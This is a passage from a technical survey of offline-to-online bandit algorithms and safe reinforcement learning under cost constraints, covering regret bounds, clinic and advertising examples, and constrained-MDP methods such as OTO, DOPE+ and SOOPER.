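Sentenac and colleagues compare the worst cases of the two rules for a single live decision, for as many live rounds as logged records, and for much longer runs. The table below omits constants and logarithms. A balanced log has N/A records of each action, and a skewed log has half its records on each of two actions and none on the others. Entries marked ≤ are those where the known lower bound has a smaller order.

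| Log | Live rounds | LCB against best | UCB against best | LCB against log | UCB against log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | √(A/N) | √(A/N) | √(A/N) | √(A/N) |
| Balanced | N | √(AN) | √(AN) | ≤ √(AN) | ≤ √(AN) |
| Balanced | T ≫ N | T√(A/N) | √(AT) | ≤ T√(A/N) | ≤ √(AT) |
| Skewed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/√N | 1 |
| Skewed | N | N | √(AN) | √N | √(AN) |
| Skewed | T ≫ N | T | √(AT) | T/√N | ≤ √(AT) |

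Pessimism has no advantage in these bounds at any horizon if the log is balanced. When the log is skewed, it has a large advantage against the logging policy but does much worse against the best action once the run is long. UCB eventually has the smaller bound against the logging policy too, because the LCB rule's loss there grows in proportion to T. The two bounds cross where T/√N equals √(AT), at about T = A·N, which is 40,000 live rounds for 20 actions and 2,000 records. With a balanced log, they cross at about T = N.

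The bounds against the best action are tight up to logarithms for any set of counts. For the LCB rule, this is the linear regret described earlier. For UCB, it follows from a lower bound that applies to every learner:

R(T) ≥ (T/31)·√( max_J |J| / (T − 1 + Σⱼ∈J nⱼ) )

J is any group of actions. Before the learner's last decision, the |J| actions in the group share at most T − 1 live observations plus the group's logged records. At least one action therefore has no more than the average number of observations, and the learner cannot reliably detect a gap smaller than about one over the square root of that average. The maximum selects the group for which this limit is worst. *Leveraging (Biased) Information* (Cheung and Lyu, 2024) had already given equivalent bounds, expressed through a linear program.

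The theory is less complete for regret against the logging policy. The bounds for UCB match when there is a single live decision. For longer runs, its lower bound is zero if the log is balanced and vanishes for any log as T grows. For the LCB rule, the upper bound contains Σᵢ √nᵢ, while the lower bound contains only √n₂, where n₂ is the second-largest count. These agree up to a constant if two actions share the log equally, but differ by a factor of A if the log is balanced. For a single decision from a balanced log, the two rules choose the same action, so UCB's lower bound also applies to LCB and closes this gap. If the log contains only one action, the LCB rule always takes it and has zero regret, although the upper bound is T√(2 log(A/δ)/N).

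### A budget drawn from the log

Sentenac and colleagues' own algorithm, OTO (short for offline-to-online), uses a budget to decide in each round between the UCB action and the LCB action. It first sets a benchmark from the log:

γ = λ₀ − αβ

Here λ₀ is the highest lower bound before the first live round, and α is a parameter that the user chooses. An LCB action's true average is never below λ₀ on the clean event, because OTO never lets a lower bound fall. Every LCB round therefore earns at least αβ more than the benchmark. The budget in round t is

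B(t) = Σᵢ Uᵢ·(λᵢ − γ) + (λ_U − γ) + (L + T − t)·αβ

Uᵢ is the number of earlier rounds in which OTO followed UCB and took action i, L is the number of earlier rounds in which it followed LCB, and λᵢ is the current lower bound of action i.

- The first term is a cautious estimate of what past UCB rounds have earned above the benchmark. It is usually negative at first.
- The second is the same estimate for the action that UCB now proposes.
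- The third credits αβ for each LCB round so far and for each of the T − t rounds after this one, as if all of those would be LCB rounds.

If B(t) is positive, OTO takes the UCB action. Otherwise it takes the LCB action.

In the clinic example with α = 0.2, the benchmark is 0.496 and each LCB round adds 0.032 cures of credit. If Y cures 40 percent of patients, the budget changes as follows.

| Round | Past UCB rounds | Proposed trial of Y | Credit | Budget | Choice |
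|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.54 | 3.19 | 2.65 | Y |
| 6 | −2.51 | −0.50 | 3.03 | 0.01 | Y |
| 7 | −2.98 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.47 | X |

From round 7 on, the clinic gives everyone X. Each LCB round adds one to L and subtracts one from T − t, so the credit stays the same and the budget never recovers. The six trials produce 1.2 fewer cures than the best action would have, and 0.7 fewer than the logging policy. If Y instead cures 80 percent of patients, its lower bound rises quickly enough to keep the budget positive, and all 100 patients get Y.

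The difficult cases lie in between. If Y cures 65 percent of patients, OTO tries it 13 times, runs out of budget and gives the other 87 patients X. This loses an expected 4.35 cures, whereas UCB would have lost none.

Conservative UCB has to build up reward above the required minimum before it can explore, because its constraint applies in every round. OTO has to meet its benchmark only by round T, so it can explore first and make up any shortfall later. Exploring early makes better use of the same number of trials, because their results can inform more of the later decisions, but it also puts most of the risk on the earliest patients.

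A clinic that does not know T can't compute the credit for later rounds, so OTO starts with a provisional horizon of 2 and doubles it whenever the round number exceeds it. Each doubling adds credit and allows a short period of exploration. The failure probability δ also has to shrink in proportion to 1/t².

Sentenac and colleagues tried crediting LCB rounds with their current lower bounds instead of the flat αβ. The LCB action's lower bound rises as the learner keeps taking it, so the budget recovered late in the run and the learner resumed exploring with little time left to benefit. Raising the benchmark along with that lower bound fixed the problem in simulations but made the guarantee harder to prove.

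### What OTO guarantees

Theorem 1 has two parts, and both hold together with probability at least 1 − 2Tδ when T is known:

R_log(T) ≤ T·(1 + α)·β

R(T) ≤ Σᵢ Δᵢ·(4 log(A/δ)/Δᵢ² − nᵢ)₊ + 12A·log(A/δ)/(αβ) + A

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The first part is 1 + α times the LCB rule's own bound. It holds because the budget is never negative after a completed round, so the learner's total reward is at least the benchmark, which is at most (1 + α)β per round below the log's average.

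The published theorem also states this bound for every earlier round t, with t in place of T. When the horizon is known, the proof supports only the weaker bound tβ + Tαβ, because by round t the learner may have already incurred some of the extra regret allowed for later rounds. When the horizon is unknown, the provisional horizon is at most 2t, so the bound becomes t(1 + 2α)β.

To bound the regret against the best action, the proof counts UCB rounds and LCB rounds separately. The usual UCB argument limits the UCB rounds with a worse action i to

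(2 log(A/δ)/Δᵢ² − nᵢ)₊ + 1

Each logged record of a worse action thus saves one live trial. (The theorem's 4 is looser than this count requires.)

The number of LCB rounds is bounded in the same way as the number of baseline rounds in Conservative UCB. At the last LCB round, the credit from earlier LCB rounds, αβ·L, was at most the debt from UCB rounds, which is at most about A·log(A/δ)/(μ⋆ − γ), plus smaller terms. Dividing by αβ bounds the number of LCB rounds. Each LCB round adds at most μ⋆ − γ to the regret, so multiplying the two bounds cancels that factor and gives the second term of the theorem, which grows with T only through the logarithm.

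A larger α makes OTO explore more, which lowers the regret from the LCB rounds (proportional to 1/α) but raises the permitted loss against the log. With α = 1, that loss is at most twice the LCB rule's bound. With a skewed log and T = N, setting α to √A makes both of OTO's bounds of order √(AN), like UCB's. For a single decision from the same log, this choice still limits the loss against the log to √(A/N), compared with 1 for UCB. No value of α is best for both measures, and the log contains no information about which matters more to the people affected.

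### Simulations and advertising data

The simulations used 20 actions with rewards of 0 or 1. The log held 2,000 records, 200 for each of the first ten actions and none for the rest. Every logged action had a mean reward of 0.5. In one problem, every unlogged action had a mean of 0.25, so the log contained the best actions. In the other, one unlogged action had a mean of 0.75. Sentenac and colleagues ran each rule 200 times, with α = 0.2 and a known horizon.

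| Best action | 200 live rounds | 2,000 live rounds |
|---|---|---|
| In the log | LCB had the lowest regret | LCB had the lowest regret |
| Not in the log | LCB beat UCB | UCB beat LCB |

In the second problem, the LCB rule loses 0.25 in every round, or 50 over the short run and 500 over the long one. UCB must try the ten unlogged actions, nine of which lose 0.5 per trial, and 200 rounds are too few to make up for those losses. OTO started out like UCB in all four cases. It switched permanently to the LCB rule in three of them and never switched in the fourth, the long run with the best action missing from the log.

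OTO behaved similarly when the horizon was unknown (with α = 0.6), except that it returned to the LCB rule whenever the provisional horizon was short, which added some regret.

The theorem doesn't explain these results, because its bounds are too loose at this size. For 2,000 live rounds, β is 0.43 and the permitted loss against the log is about 1,020, although even the worst action would lose only 500. The term for the LCB rounds alone is about 51,000.

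A second experiment used records of mobile advertisements from the company Avazu. Each of the seven actions was a model that picks one of ten advertisements, and the reward was 1 if the user clicked. The first model, trained on 30,000 records, made all 30,000 choices in the log, so the log held no data on the other six models, which were newer. In one setting, one of the newer models was better than the first model, and in the other they were all worse.

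| Newer models | 3,000 live rounds | 300,000 live rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One is better | LCB beat UCB | UCB beat LCB |
| All are worse | LCB beat UCB | LCB beat UCB, by less |

OTO performed nearly as well as the better rule each time. It worked almost equally well with α = 0.3 and α = 1. With α = 0 it reproduced the LCB rule, and with α = 5 it behaved more like UCB.

The company in this experiment could also have skipped live trials and chosen the model with the lowest prediction error on a held-out part of the log. This method did worse than the others in every setting. The model it selected had an error of 0.566 on the log, against 0.666 for the running model. On a representative sample of advertisements, the selected model's error was 0.640, against 0.394 for the running model. The log contained only advertisements that the running model had picked, and the new models had learned from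 that selection.

### When actions share information

The bounds so far grow with the number of actions because data on one action give no information about another's reward. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the method to rewards that are linear in d known features. Its algorithm, LinOtO, can use data on actions with similar features to estimate the reward of an action that never appears in the log.

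An action's width now depends on how well the data cover its combination of features. If a is the action's feature vector, the width is a confidence radius times √(aᵀV⁻¹a), where V is the sum of aaᵀ over all records. If each action has its own feature, V is a diagonal matrix of the counts nᵢ, and the square root becomes 1/√nᵢ as before.

The benchmark needs a new bound on the average width over the log. The average of aᵀV⁻¹a over the N records is exactly d/N, whatever the log contains, so the average of its square root is at most √(d/N). With high probability, the first LCB action therefore loses at most

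2S, where S = √(d·(8d log 6 + 8 log(1/δ)) / N)

against the log. The number of actions doesn't appear. But the confidence radius itself grows with √d, which makes S of order d/√N. With 20 features and a 5 percent failure probability, 2S falls below 1, the largest possible loss, only after about 25,000 records.

LinOtO sets its benchmark αS below the first LCB action's lower bound. Its budget is the sum of the current lower bounds of all past actions and the proposed one, minus the benchmark for each of those rounds. The budget doesn't count future rounds, so the learner usually begins with LCB actions and explores once the budget is large enough. OTO usually explores first and plays LCB actions later.

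The guarantees have the same structure as OTO's. Against the log, LinOtO loses at most 2(α + 2)·S·T, which is of the same order as the LCB rule's bound up to a logarithm. Against the best action, its regret is at most of order

√(d·d_eff·T) + d^2.5·w / (αS·(Δ_off + αS))

up to logarithms. The effective dimension d_eff counts the directions in feature space that the log covers poorly, w is √(aᵀV⁻¹a) for the best action with V taken from the log alone, and Δ_off is the gap of the first LCB action. The first term comes from UCB rounds and the second from LCB rounds, whose number the proof limits by the same argument about debt and credit.

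If α stays fixed as the log grows, S and the loss per round against the log both shrink, but the bound on the number of LCB rounds increases. If α grows like √N, the number of LCB rounds stays limited, but the guarantee against the log no longer improves with more data. Chandak and colleagues leave the best choice of α open.

The simulations used 100 random actions with 20 features. With 100 records spread over ten suboptimal actions, LinOtO's regret stayed close to the LCB rule's over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds, LinOtO's regret flattened out like UCB's, while the LCB rule's kept growing linearly. When the log included the best action, the LCB rule had almost no regret, and UCB and LinOtO had slightly more because they explored.

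LinOtO also came closer to UCB when the log, which lacked the best action, grew from 100 to 1,000 records. However, α was 0.0001 with the smaller log and 0.01 with the larger one, so the extra data may not be the only cause. Each result is an average of five runs. The tiny values of α suggest that S is far too large to be a practical unit of caution.

If the log covers all but k of the d directions well, the first term of LinOtO's bound becomes √(dkT), because the confidence radius allows for errors in every direction, including those the log already covers well. *Gaussian-Width Bounds for Offline-to-Online Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Tkachuk and colleagues, 2026) improves this to k√T with a method that discards actions in phases and counts only the errors that still matter. With d = 20 and k = 5, the bound is half as large. When the actions are all vectors of length at most 1, no learner can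 improve on this order. This result applies only to regret against the best action, and no comparable lower bound is known for regret against the log with linear rewards.

### When the log no longer describes the present

All of these guarantees assume that live rewards follow the same distributions as logged ones, which would not hold if the patients changed. They also assume that the number of records of each action was fixed in advance. Doctors who changed their prescriptions as results came in would violate this assumption.

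Cheung and Lyu prove that to detect such a change reliably, a learner must give up some of the benefit of using the log when nothing has changed. Their example has two problems with the same log, in which action 1 is slightly better. Live rewards match the log in the first problem, but action 2 has become better in the second. A learner that uses the log to improve substantially on UCB in the first problem takes action 2 too rarely to notice the change in the second, and its regret there exceeds the order of √T even if the log is infinitely large.

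A learner can do better if it knows a limit V on how far each action's average may have moved between the logged and live data. Cheung and Lyu's MIN-UCB computes two upper bounds for each action, one from live data alone and one from all the data, and uses the lower one. The second bound includes an extra margin of V times the logged share of the data. With 100 live and 400 logged observations and V = 0.05, this margin is 0.04. If the width from live data alone is 0.45, the pooled width is 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24, so the logged data helps. With V = 0.5 the pooled width would be 0.60, and if the live and pooled averages are similar, MIN-UCB uses the bound from live data alone.

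OTO has no such correction, and it is especially vulnerable because it never lets a lower bound fall. If treatment X cured 60 percent of patients in the log but only 40 percent of current patients, its lower bound would stay at 0.53 or higher, no matter how many current patients it failed to cure.

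## Limits on harmful costs

If a new treatment cures more patients than the old one but also causes more strokes, every earlier test that compares cure rates favours it. To limit strokes, the clinic has to record a cost for each patient as well as whether they were cured, and keep the expected cost under a limit while maximizing cures. An MDP with such a limit is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

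The learner must also estimate costs from data. Its cautious estimate is the highest plausible cost, which is the average cost so far plus a confidence width. This corresponds to the lower bound on reward, since a cost is a negative reward. On the clean event, if an action's cautious cost estimate is within the limit, its true cost is too.

Underestimating a good action has worse consequences here. A high enough average reward can offset an LCB penalty, but a cautious cost estimate above the limit excludes the action however many patients it cures. The excluded action then never gets the trials that would narrow its confidence interval.

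### A treatment that fails the cautious test

Suppose the clinic accepts serious side effects in at most 10 percent of patients. The old treatment, which the clinic knows well, cures 50 percent and harms 5 percent. A new one cures 80 percent and harms exactly 10 percent, so giving it to everyone is the best policy within the limit. The clinic's estimates for the new treatment happen to be right, but their width is 0.15. Its cautious cost is therefore 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25, which is over the limit, so the clinic rejects the best policy. If everyone gets the old treatment, the width never shrinks and the clinic keeps losing 0.30 cures per patient.

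The old treatment's cost is 0.05 below the limit. This slack allows the clinic to try the new treatment on some patients, chosen at random. If each patient gets it with probability p, the cautious cost of the mixture is 0.25p + 0.05(1 − p), which is within the limit as long as p is at most 0.25. In general,

p = slack / (slack + excess)

where the excess is how far the new treatment's cautious cost lies above the limit. Each trial needs excess/slack patients on the baseline to offset it, which here is 0.15/0.05 = 3. The trials narrow the width, the excess shrinks, and the share of patients on the new treatment rises towards 1.

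The learner also has to prefer the mixture, which cures 57.5 percent of patients, to its other options. Suppose the clinic knows a third treatment well, and it cures 65 percent and harms 10 percent. A learner that compares estimated cure rates gives everyone the third treatment, learns nothing about the new one and permanently loses 0.15 per patient. The usual UCB bonus of one width raises the mixture's score only to 0.61, still below the third treatment's 0.65.

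For each patient given the new treatment, the mixture gives three the baseline and loses 0.30 cures on each of them, or 0.90 in total. Adding 0.90 to the new treatment's estimated cure rate offsets this loss and raises the mixture's score to 0.25 × 1.70 + 0.75 × 0.50 = 0.80, the value of the best policy. A cure rate of 1.70 is impossible, but capping it at 1 would reduce the mixture's score to 0.625, and the clinic would return to the third treatment.

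*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) uses this repair for bandits, with a reward bonus that depends on 1/slack. If the baseline's cost is unknown, the learner first plays the baseline until its cautious estimate of the slack is at least half the true value.

### Why regret grows as the slack shrinks

Let bᵢ be the confidence width for both the reward and the cost of action i, and let b⋆ be the width for the best action. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. On the clean event, the best action's estimated cost is at most b⋆ above its true cost, and the learner adds another b⋆ to the estimate. The learner therefore overstates the cost by at most 2b⋆. Each trial of the best action then requires at most 2b⋆/slack baseline rounds, and each of those rounds loses at most 1 in reward.

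A bonus of bᵢ + 2bᵢ/slack for every action then guarantees that at least one mixture passes the cautious test and scores μ⋆ or more. The learner picks the highest-scoring policy that passes, so the policy it picks scores at least μ⋆, and any regret in that round comes from overestimating that policy's reward. Action i's score is at most (2 + 2/slack)·bᵢ above its true average, so the expected regret in a round is at most 2 + 2/slack times the expected width bᵢ of the action taken.

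If the width after n pulls is √(L/n), the widths over N pulls of one action add up to at most 2√(L·N). Over all A actions and T rounds, the sum is at most 2√(A·T·L), which gives

R(T) ≤ (4 + 4/slack)·√(A·T·L)

apart from the first pull of each action. Without a cost limit, the same argument gives 4√(A·T·L), so a slack of 0.05 multiplies the bound by 21.

In the clinic with only the old and new treatments, the width √(2 log T / N) and cautious costs capped at 1, about 7,700 of the first 10,000 patients would get the old treatment. The clinic would lose about 2,300 of the 3,000 extra cures possible with the new one. Over a million patients, about 189,000 would get the old treatment, and the clinic would lose 57,000 of 300,000 extra cures. If the old treatment harmed nobody, the slack would double and the loss over a million patients would fall to about 30,000 cures.

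This regret keeps growing like √T because the new treatment's harm rate equals the limit, so the excess never reaches zero. If the new treatment harmed 7 percent of patients, it would pass the test once its confidence width fell to 0.03, after about 30,700 trials, and the clinic could then drop the baseline.

### No violation in any episode

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to K episodes of H steps, with S states and A actions. The limit now applies to a policy's expected total cost over an episode. The learner knows a baseline policy and its expected total cost, and the slack is the limit minus that cost. The slack can be as large as H, since each step costs at most 1.

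A policy's cost now also depends on which states it reaches, so the penalty has to cover errors in the estimated transition probabilities. The OptPess-LP algorithm does this by multiplying the cost width by 1 + HS. At first even the baseline fails the test, because the test uses the estimated model. The learner therefore runs the baseline until the baseline's cautious cost is less than halfway from its true cost to the limit. From then on, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that pass.

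The proof again mixes the best policy with the baseline and uses a reward bonus to cover the loss. The bonus is

1 + HS + 4H(1 + HS)/slack

widths. For ten steps, 20 states and a slack of 1, that is 8,241 widths. With high probability no episode's policy exceeds the limit, and regret is of order H³·√(S³AK)/slack, plus a term that does not grow with K apart from logarithms.

Two later algorithms reduced the penalty. DOPE, by Bura and colleagues in 2022, removed a factor of √S from the regret. DOPE+, by Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, published in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal*, removed a factor of √H. It also has no violation in any episode, with high probability, and its regret is of order

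H^2.5 · S · √(AK) / slack

The improvement comes from the same fact about variance that helped with logged data. DOPE's penalty allows for a total variance of H³ over an episode, but Yu and colleagues prove that the per-step variances sum to at most 2H².

The best known lower bound in this comparison is H^1.5·√(SAK), which comes from MDPs without a cost limit. The table shows the ratio of each upper bound to this lower bound, leaving out constants and logarithms.

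| Algorithm | Upper bound ÷ lower bound | Ratio for H = 10, S = 20, slack = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H^1.5 · S / slack | 632 |
| DOPE | H^1.5 · √S / slack | 141 |
| DOPE+ | H · √S / slack | 45 |

If the slack is proportional to H, the remaining distance for DOPE+ is a factor of √S.

In an experiment with three states and episodes of 30 steps, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE over 200,000 episodes, and neither violated the limit. The theory's penalties are much too large for such a run. In the paper's 2024 preprint, the penalty includes a term of at least 10,000·H²S² divided by the number of visits. With H = 30 and S = 3, this term would still be above 400 per step after 200,000 episodes, although a step can cost at most 1. With penalties that large, the learner could never leave the baseline, so the experiment presumably used smaller ones.

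### Finding a baseline with more slack

A learner that starts with a poor baseline may be able to find a better one safely. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) distinguishes the slack d of the given baseline from ρ, the largest slack that any policy has. Its algorithm, MA-OPS, first searches for a policy with a large slack, ignoring reward. The search stops when a pessimistic estimate of the candidate's slack is at least half an optimistic estimate of ρ. Until then, the algorithm mixes each candidate with the original baseline to keep every episode within the limit.

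Ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the problem, regret over K episodes is of order √K/ρ + 1/(dρ). With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and a million episodes, this is 11,000, compared with 100,000 for √K/d. The result holds even if the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes.

A matching lower bound shows that a learner with zero violations can't avoid the inverse-slack factor 1/ρ in its regret. Suppose the expected cost of the most rewarding action is either exactly at the limit or about 1/√K above it, a difference too small to detect reliably in K episodes. To be safe in the second case, the learner must give other actions a probability of about 1/(ρ√K) in each episode, by the same mixing formula as before. Because it can't reliably tell the cases apart, it must do the same in the first case, where this caution is unnecessary and adds about √K/ρ to the regret over K episodes.

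A learner that only has to deliver one good policy at the end also needs more episodes when the limit is strict. The method in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) needs about SAH³/ε² episodes to find a policy within ε of the best if the policy may exceed the limit by ε, and about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) if it must not exceed the limit at all. Here ζ measures the size of the feasible region, as ρ does above. For H = 10 and ζ = 1, the strict limit requires 100 times as many episodes.

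### Optimism about harm as well as reward

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) objects to randomizing between actions so that a safety limit is met only on average. In its example, one treatment has reward ½ and no cost, and another has reward 1 and a cost of 1. If the average cost may not exceed 0.1, a clinic maximizes average reward by giving the second treatment to a tenth of patients, knowing that it will harm every one of them.

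An alternative applies the limit to each action separately. Among the actions whose lower bound on cost is within the limit, the learner takes the one with the highest upper bound on reward. It therefore treats an action as safe until the data show otherwise, and needs no known baseline.

Let τ be the limit, cᵢ the average cost of action i and μ⋆ the average reward of the best safe action. Action i then has two gaps, each set to zero if negative:

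- the inefficiency gap Δᵢ = μ⋆ − μᵢ
- the safety gap Γᵢ = cᵢ − τ

Each round adds the larger of the two to the regret, so a high reward cannot make up for excess harm.

The proof counts pulls much as the UCB proof did. On the clean event, an unsafe action's lower bound is at least cᵢ − 2bᵢ, so the action can stay in the permitted set only while 2bᵢ ≥ Γᵢ. With the usual width, this allows about 8 log T / Γᵢ² pulls. The best safe action always stays in the set because its lower bound is below its true cost, which is within the limit. An inefficient action is therefore pulled only if its upper confidence bound on reward is at least as high as the best safe action's, and UCB's usual bound of about 8 log T / Δᵢ² pulls applies.

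An action that is both unsafe and inefficient has to pass both tests, so the larger gap sets its limit. Multiplying pulls by the regret per pull gives

R(T) ≤ Σᵢ 8 log T / max(Δᵢ, Γᵢ)

plus a constant. Chen and colleagues use a more precise confidence bound with better constants. They also prove that any algorithm with low regret on every problem must take each worse action a number of times proportional to log T. For actions that are both unsafe and inefficient, their upper bound may be up to twice the lower one.

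To compare the two designs, suppose the clinic's new treatment harms 25 percent of patients instead of 10, and the old treatment is the only alternative. Suppose also that all estimates are exact and a million patients arrive.

| Design | Patients on the new treatment | Harmed | Cured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious about cost, with mixing | 225,000 | 95,000 | 568,000 |
| Optimistic about cost | 1,228 | 50,000 | 500,000 |

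The cautious learner keeps every patient's expected harm within 10 percent before the random draw, yet it harms nearly twice as many people as the optimistic learner. It uses all the harm the limit permits because doing so cures more patients. The optimistic learner starts by giving 1,228 patients in a row a treatment that breaks the limit, then never gives it again. Which learner is safer depends on whether the limit is meant for the average patient or for each treatment decision.

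The simulations by Chen and colleagues show a similar contrast. In a problem where a single action was the best policy, their learner took unsafe actions about 550 times in 50,000 rounds, while two methods designed for mixtures of actions did so at least 8,000 times.

They also used results from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, with a limit of 21 percent on infections.

| Dose | Response | Infections | Larger gap |
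|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mg | 36.0% | 16.0% | 0.109 |
| 25 mg | 34.0% | 25.9% | 0.129 |
| 75 mg (best safe dose) | 46.9% | 18.4% | 0 |
| 150 mg | 46.5% | 20.9% | 0.004 |
| 300 mg | 53.7% | 29.3% | 0.083 |

The bound on unsafe pulls covers the 25 and 300 mg doses. Its main term is 81 log t, or about 880 after 50,000 patients, and the observed number of unsafe pulls stayed well below the bound. The main term of the regret bound is 137 log t. About 125 of the 137 comes from the 150 mg dose, which is almost as good as the best dose.

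Chen and colleagues accept some unsafe pulls because slightly exceeding the safety limit, for example by causing somewhat more nausea than desired, may be worth risking for a few patients if it helps find a better drug for everyone. Their regret therefore weights each unsafe pull by how far it exceeds the limit. The 150 mg dose would exceed a 20 percent limit by 0.9 percentage points, and they expect the learner would treat about 100,000 patients before giving this dose to fewer than a third of them. A very large number of patients would receive an unsafe dose, but the added harm to each would be small. The argument for accepting unsafe pulls is much weaker when the harm is irreversible.

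Logarithmic counts also depend on a finite list of actions. *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits*, a follow-up by Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama (2022), proves that with a continuous range of actions, regret and violations of order √T can be unavoidable even when the gaps are large. This is because the learner cannot locate exactly where actions become unsafe.

### Violations at single steps

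A limit on an episode's total cost allows one high-cost step if the other steps have low costs. For example, a ten-step episode with a total limit of 1 can include one step with a cost of 0.9 if the other nine have no cost. That step would exceed a per-step limit of 0.1 by 0.8.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) adds up the amounts by which cost exceeds the limit at each step, and steps below the limit don't offset them. Its algorithm, SUCBVI, is optimistic about both reward and cost. It also works backwards from the last step, marking a state as unsafe if every action there may lead to an unsafe state. For example, a self-driving car has to brake before a collision becomes unavoidable.

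The learner starts with no data on which states can follow an action, and it treats only the transitions it has already observed as possible. Each combination of state, action, step and next state can be new only once, so there are at most S²AH unexpected transitions. Each affects at most one episode of H steps, so together they add at most S²AH² to the total violation. The rest of the violation comes from uncertainty about costs and is of order √(S·HK), or S/C if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least C.

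Some violation is unavoidable when the learner knows no safe policy in advance. Xiong and colleagues prove that any algorithm with sufficiently low regret on all problems has an expected violation of order √(S·HK) on some problem. The zero-violation guarantees of OptPess-LP and its successors depend on knowing a safe policy in advance.

| Method | Known in advance | Limit applies to | Violation |
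|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP, DOPE, DOPE+ | A safe baseline and its cost | Expected cost of each episode | None |
| OptPess-PrimalDual, also by Liu and colleagues | The cost of some safe policy, but not the policy | Total over episodes, with offsets | Bounded as K grows |
| Doubly optimistic bandit | Nothing | Each action | Order log T unsafe pulls |
| SUCBVI | That a safe policy exists | Each step | Order √K, or logarithmic with a gap |

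In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) allow costs to depend on the action and the step as well as the state. Their algorithm, SVAE, has a violation of order H√(SAK) + S²AH². This improves to SAH/C + S²AH² if every action over the limit exceeds it by at least C.

The regret bound separates the difficulty of learning rewards from the difficulty of identifying unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the limit by 0.1 has a difficulty of 1/0.1² = 100, roughly the number of trials needed to rule it out. An action that is itself harmless but leads 1 percent of the time to a state with two actions that both exceed the limit by 0.1 has a difficulty of (100 + 100)/0.01 = 20,000. If the total reward of every safe policy is deterministic, regret on a fixed problem grows only logarithmically or as a power of the logarithm, but a lower bound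 shows that identifying unsafe actions still adds regret.

SVAE narrows its reward widths when the observed rewards vary little, but it does not do the same for costs. An action that causes a rare disaster has no observed variation in cost until the first disaster.

### Falling back on a safe policy mid-episode

The methods described so far either count visits to a finite list of states or have no states at all. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, which works with continuous states such as a robot's position and speed. SOOPER starts from a cautious prior policy, learned in a simulator or from logged data, that is safe under every plausible model of the environment.

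Before each step, the learner proposes an action and checks whether

cost so far + cautious cost from here on < budget

The second term is the expected cost of taking the proposed action and then following the prior policy, plus a penalty for uncertain predictions. Later costs are discounted, so they count for less. If the test fails, the prior policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10, 4 has already been used, and the predicted further cost is 3. A penalty of 2 brings the total to 9, so the proposed action is allowed, but a penalty of 4 would bring it to 11 and rule the action out.

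The mixing methods choose between the baseline and a riskier policy before the episode starts. SOOPER can begin with the riskier policy and switch to the prior policy when the costs or the uncertainty become too high. It can therefore visit places that the prior policy would avoid, as long as the prior policy could still finish the episode within the budget.

The learner trains its own policy in a simulation based on the data collected so far. A simulated episode ends as soon as the test would fail, and the learner receives a cautious estimate of what the prior policy would earn from that point. This teaches it to avoid triggering the fallback when a better safe route exists. A bonus for uncertain states encourages exploration, which shrinks the penalties and so lets more policies pass the test.

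Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in all N episodes and regret is at most of order

Γ^(7/2) · √N

Γ is the maximal information gain, which measures how much one could learn about the environment's dynamics from the data. It is larger for more complex dynamics. Γ also grows with N, and the bound is sublinear only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7). Earlier guarantees for comparable methods covered only the final policy and allowed arbitrarily poor performance during learning.

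The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, with known constants, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are valid. It also assumes that from every state the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ, which does not ensure valid estimates.

The experiments compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks from the RWRL, SafetyGym and RaceCar benchmarks. Each method started from a prior policy trained under slightly wrong dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit on all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did. It also stayed within the limit when it learned to swing up a pendulum from camera images. It did so again, and outperformed the other methods, when it started from a policy trained on two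 million logged transitions of a navigation task.

Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car, with 60 control decisions per second. The car started with a policy learned in a simulator and had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. Over five runs, the final policy earned about twice the reward of the starting policy, and the measured average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

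A limit on average cost permits occasional collisions, and the paper leaves guarantees about particular dangerous states to future work. SOOPER also needs a reset after each episode, which is possible with a model car but not with a hospital patient.

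## A pessimistic agent that can defer to a mentor

When mistakes cannot be undone, a learner cannot safely find out by trial which actions are harmful, but it can watch someone who knows how to act. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design an idealized agent that values policies pessimistically and sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. The mentor may be a person or an existing trusted policy. Its actions supply outside data, without which a pessimistic learner can neglect a good action forever.

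The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, and the agent may never see the same situation twice, so the environment need not be a finite-state MDP. The agent has a countable set of world models, each of which gives probabilities for the next observation and reward after any history and action. It starts with a prior probability for each model and updates these by Bayes' rule.

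### The worst plausible world model

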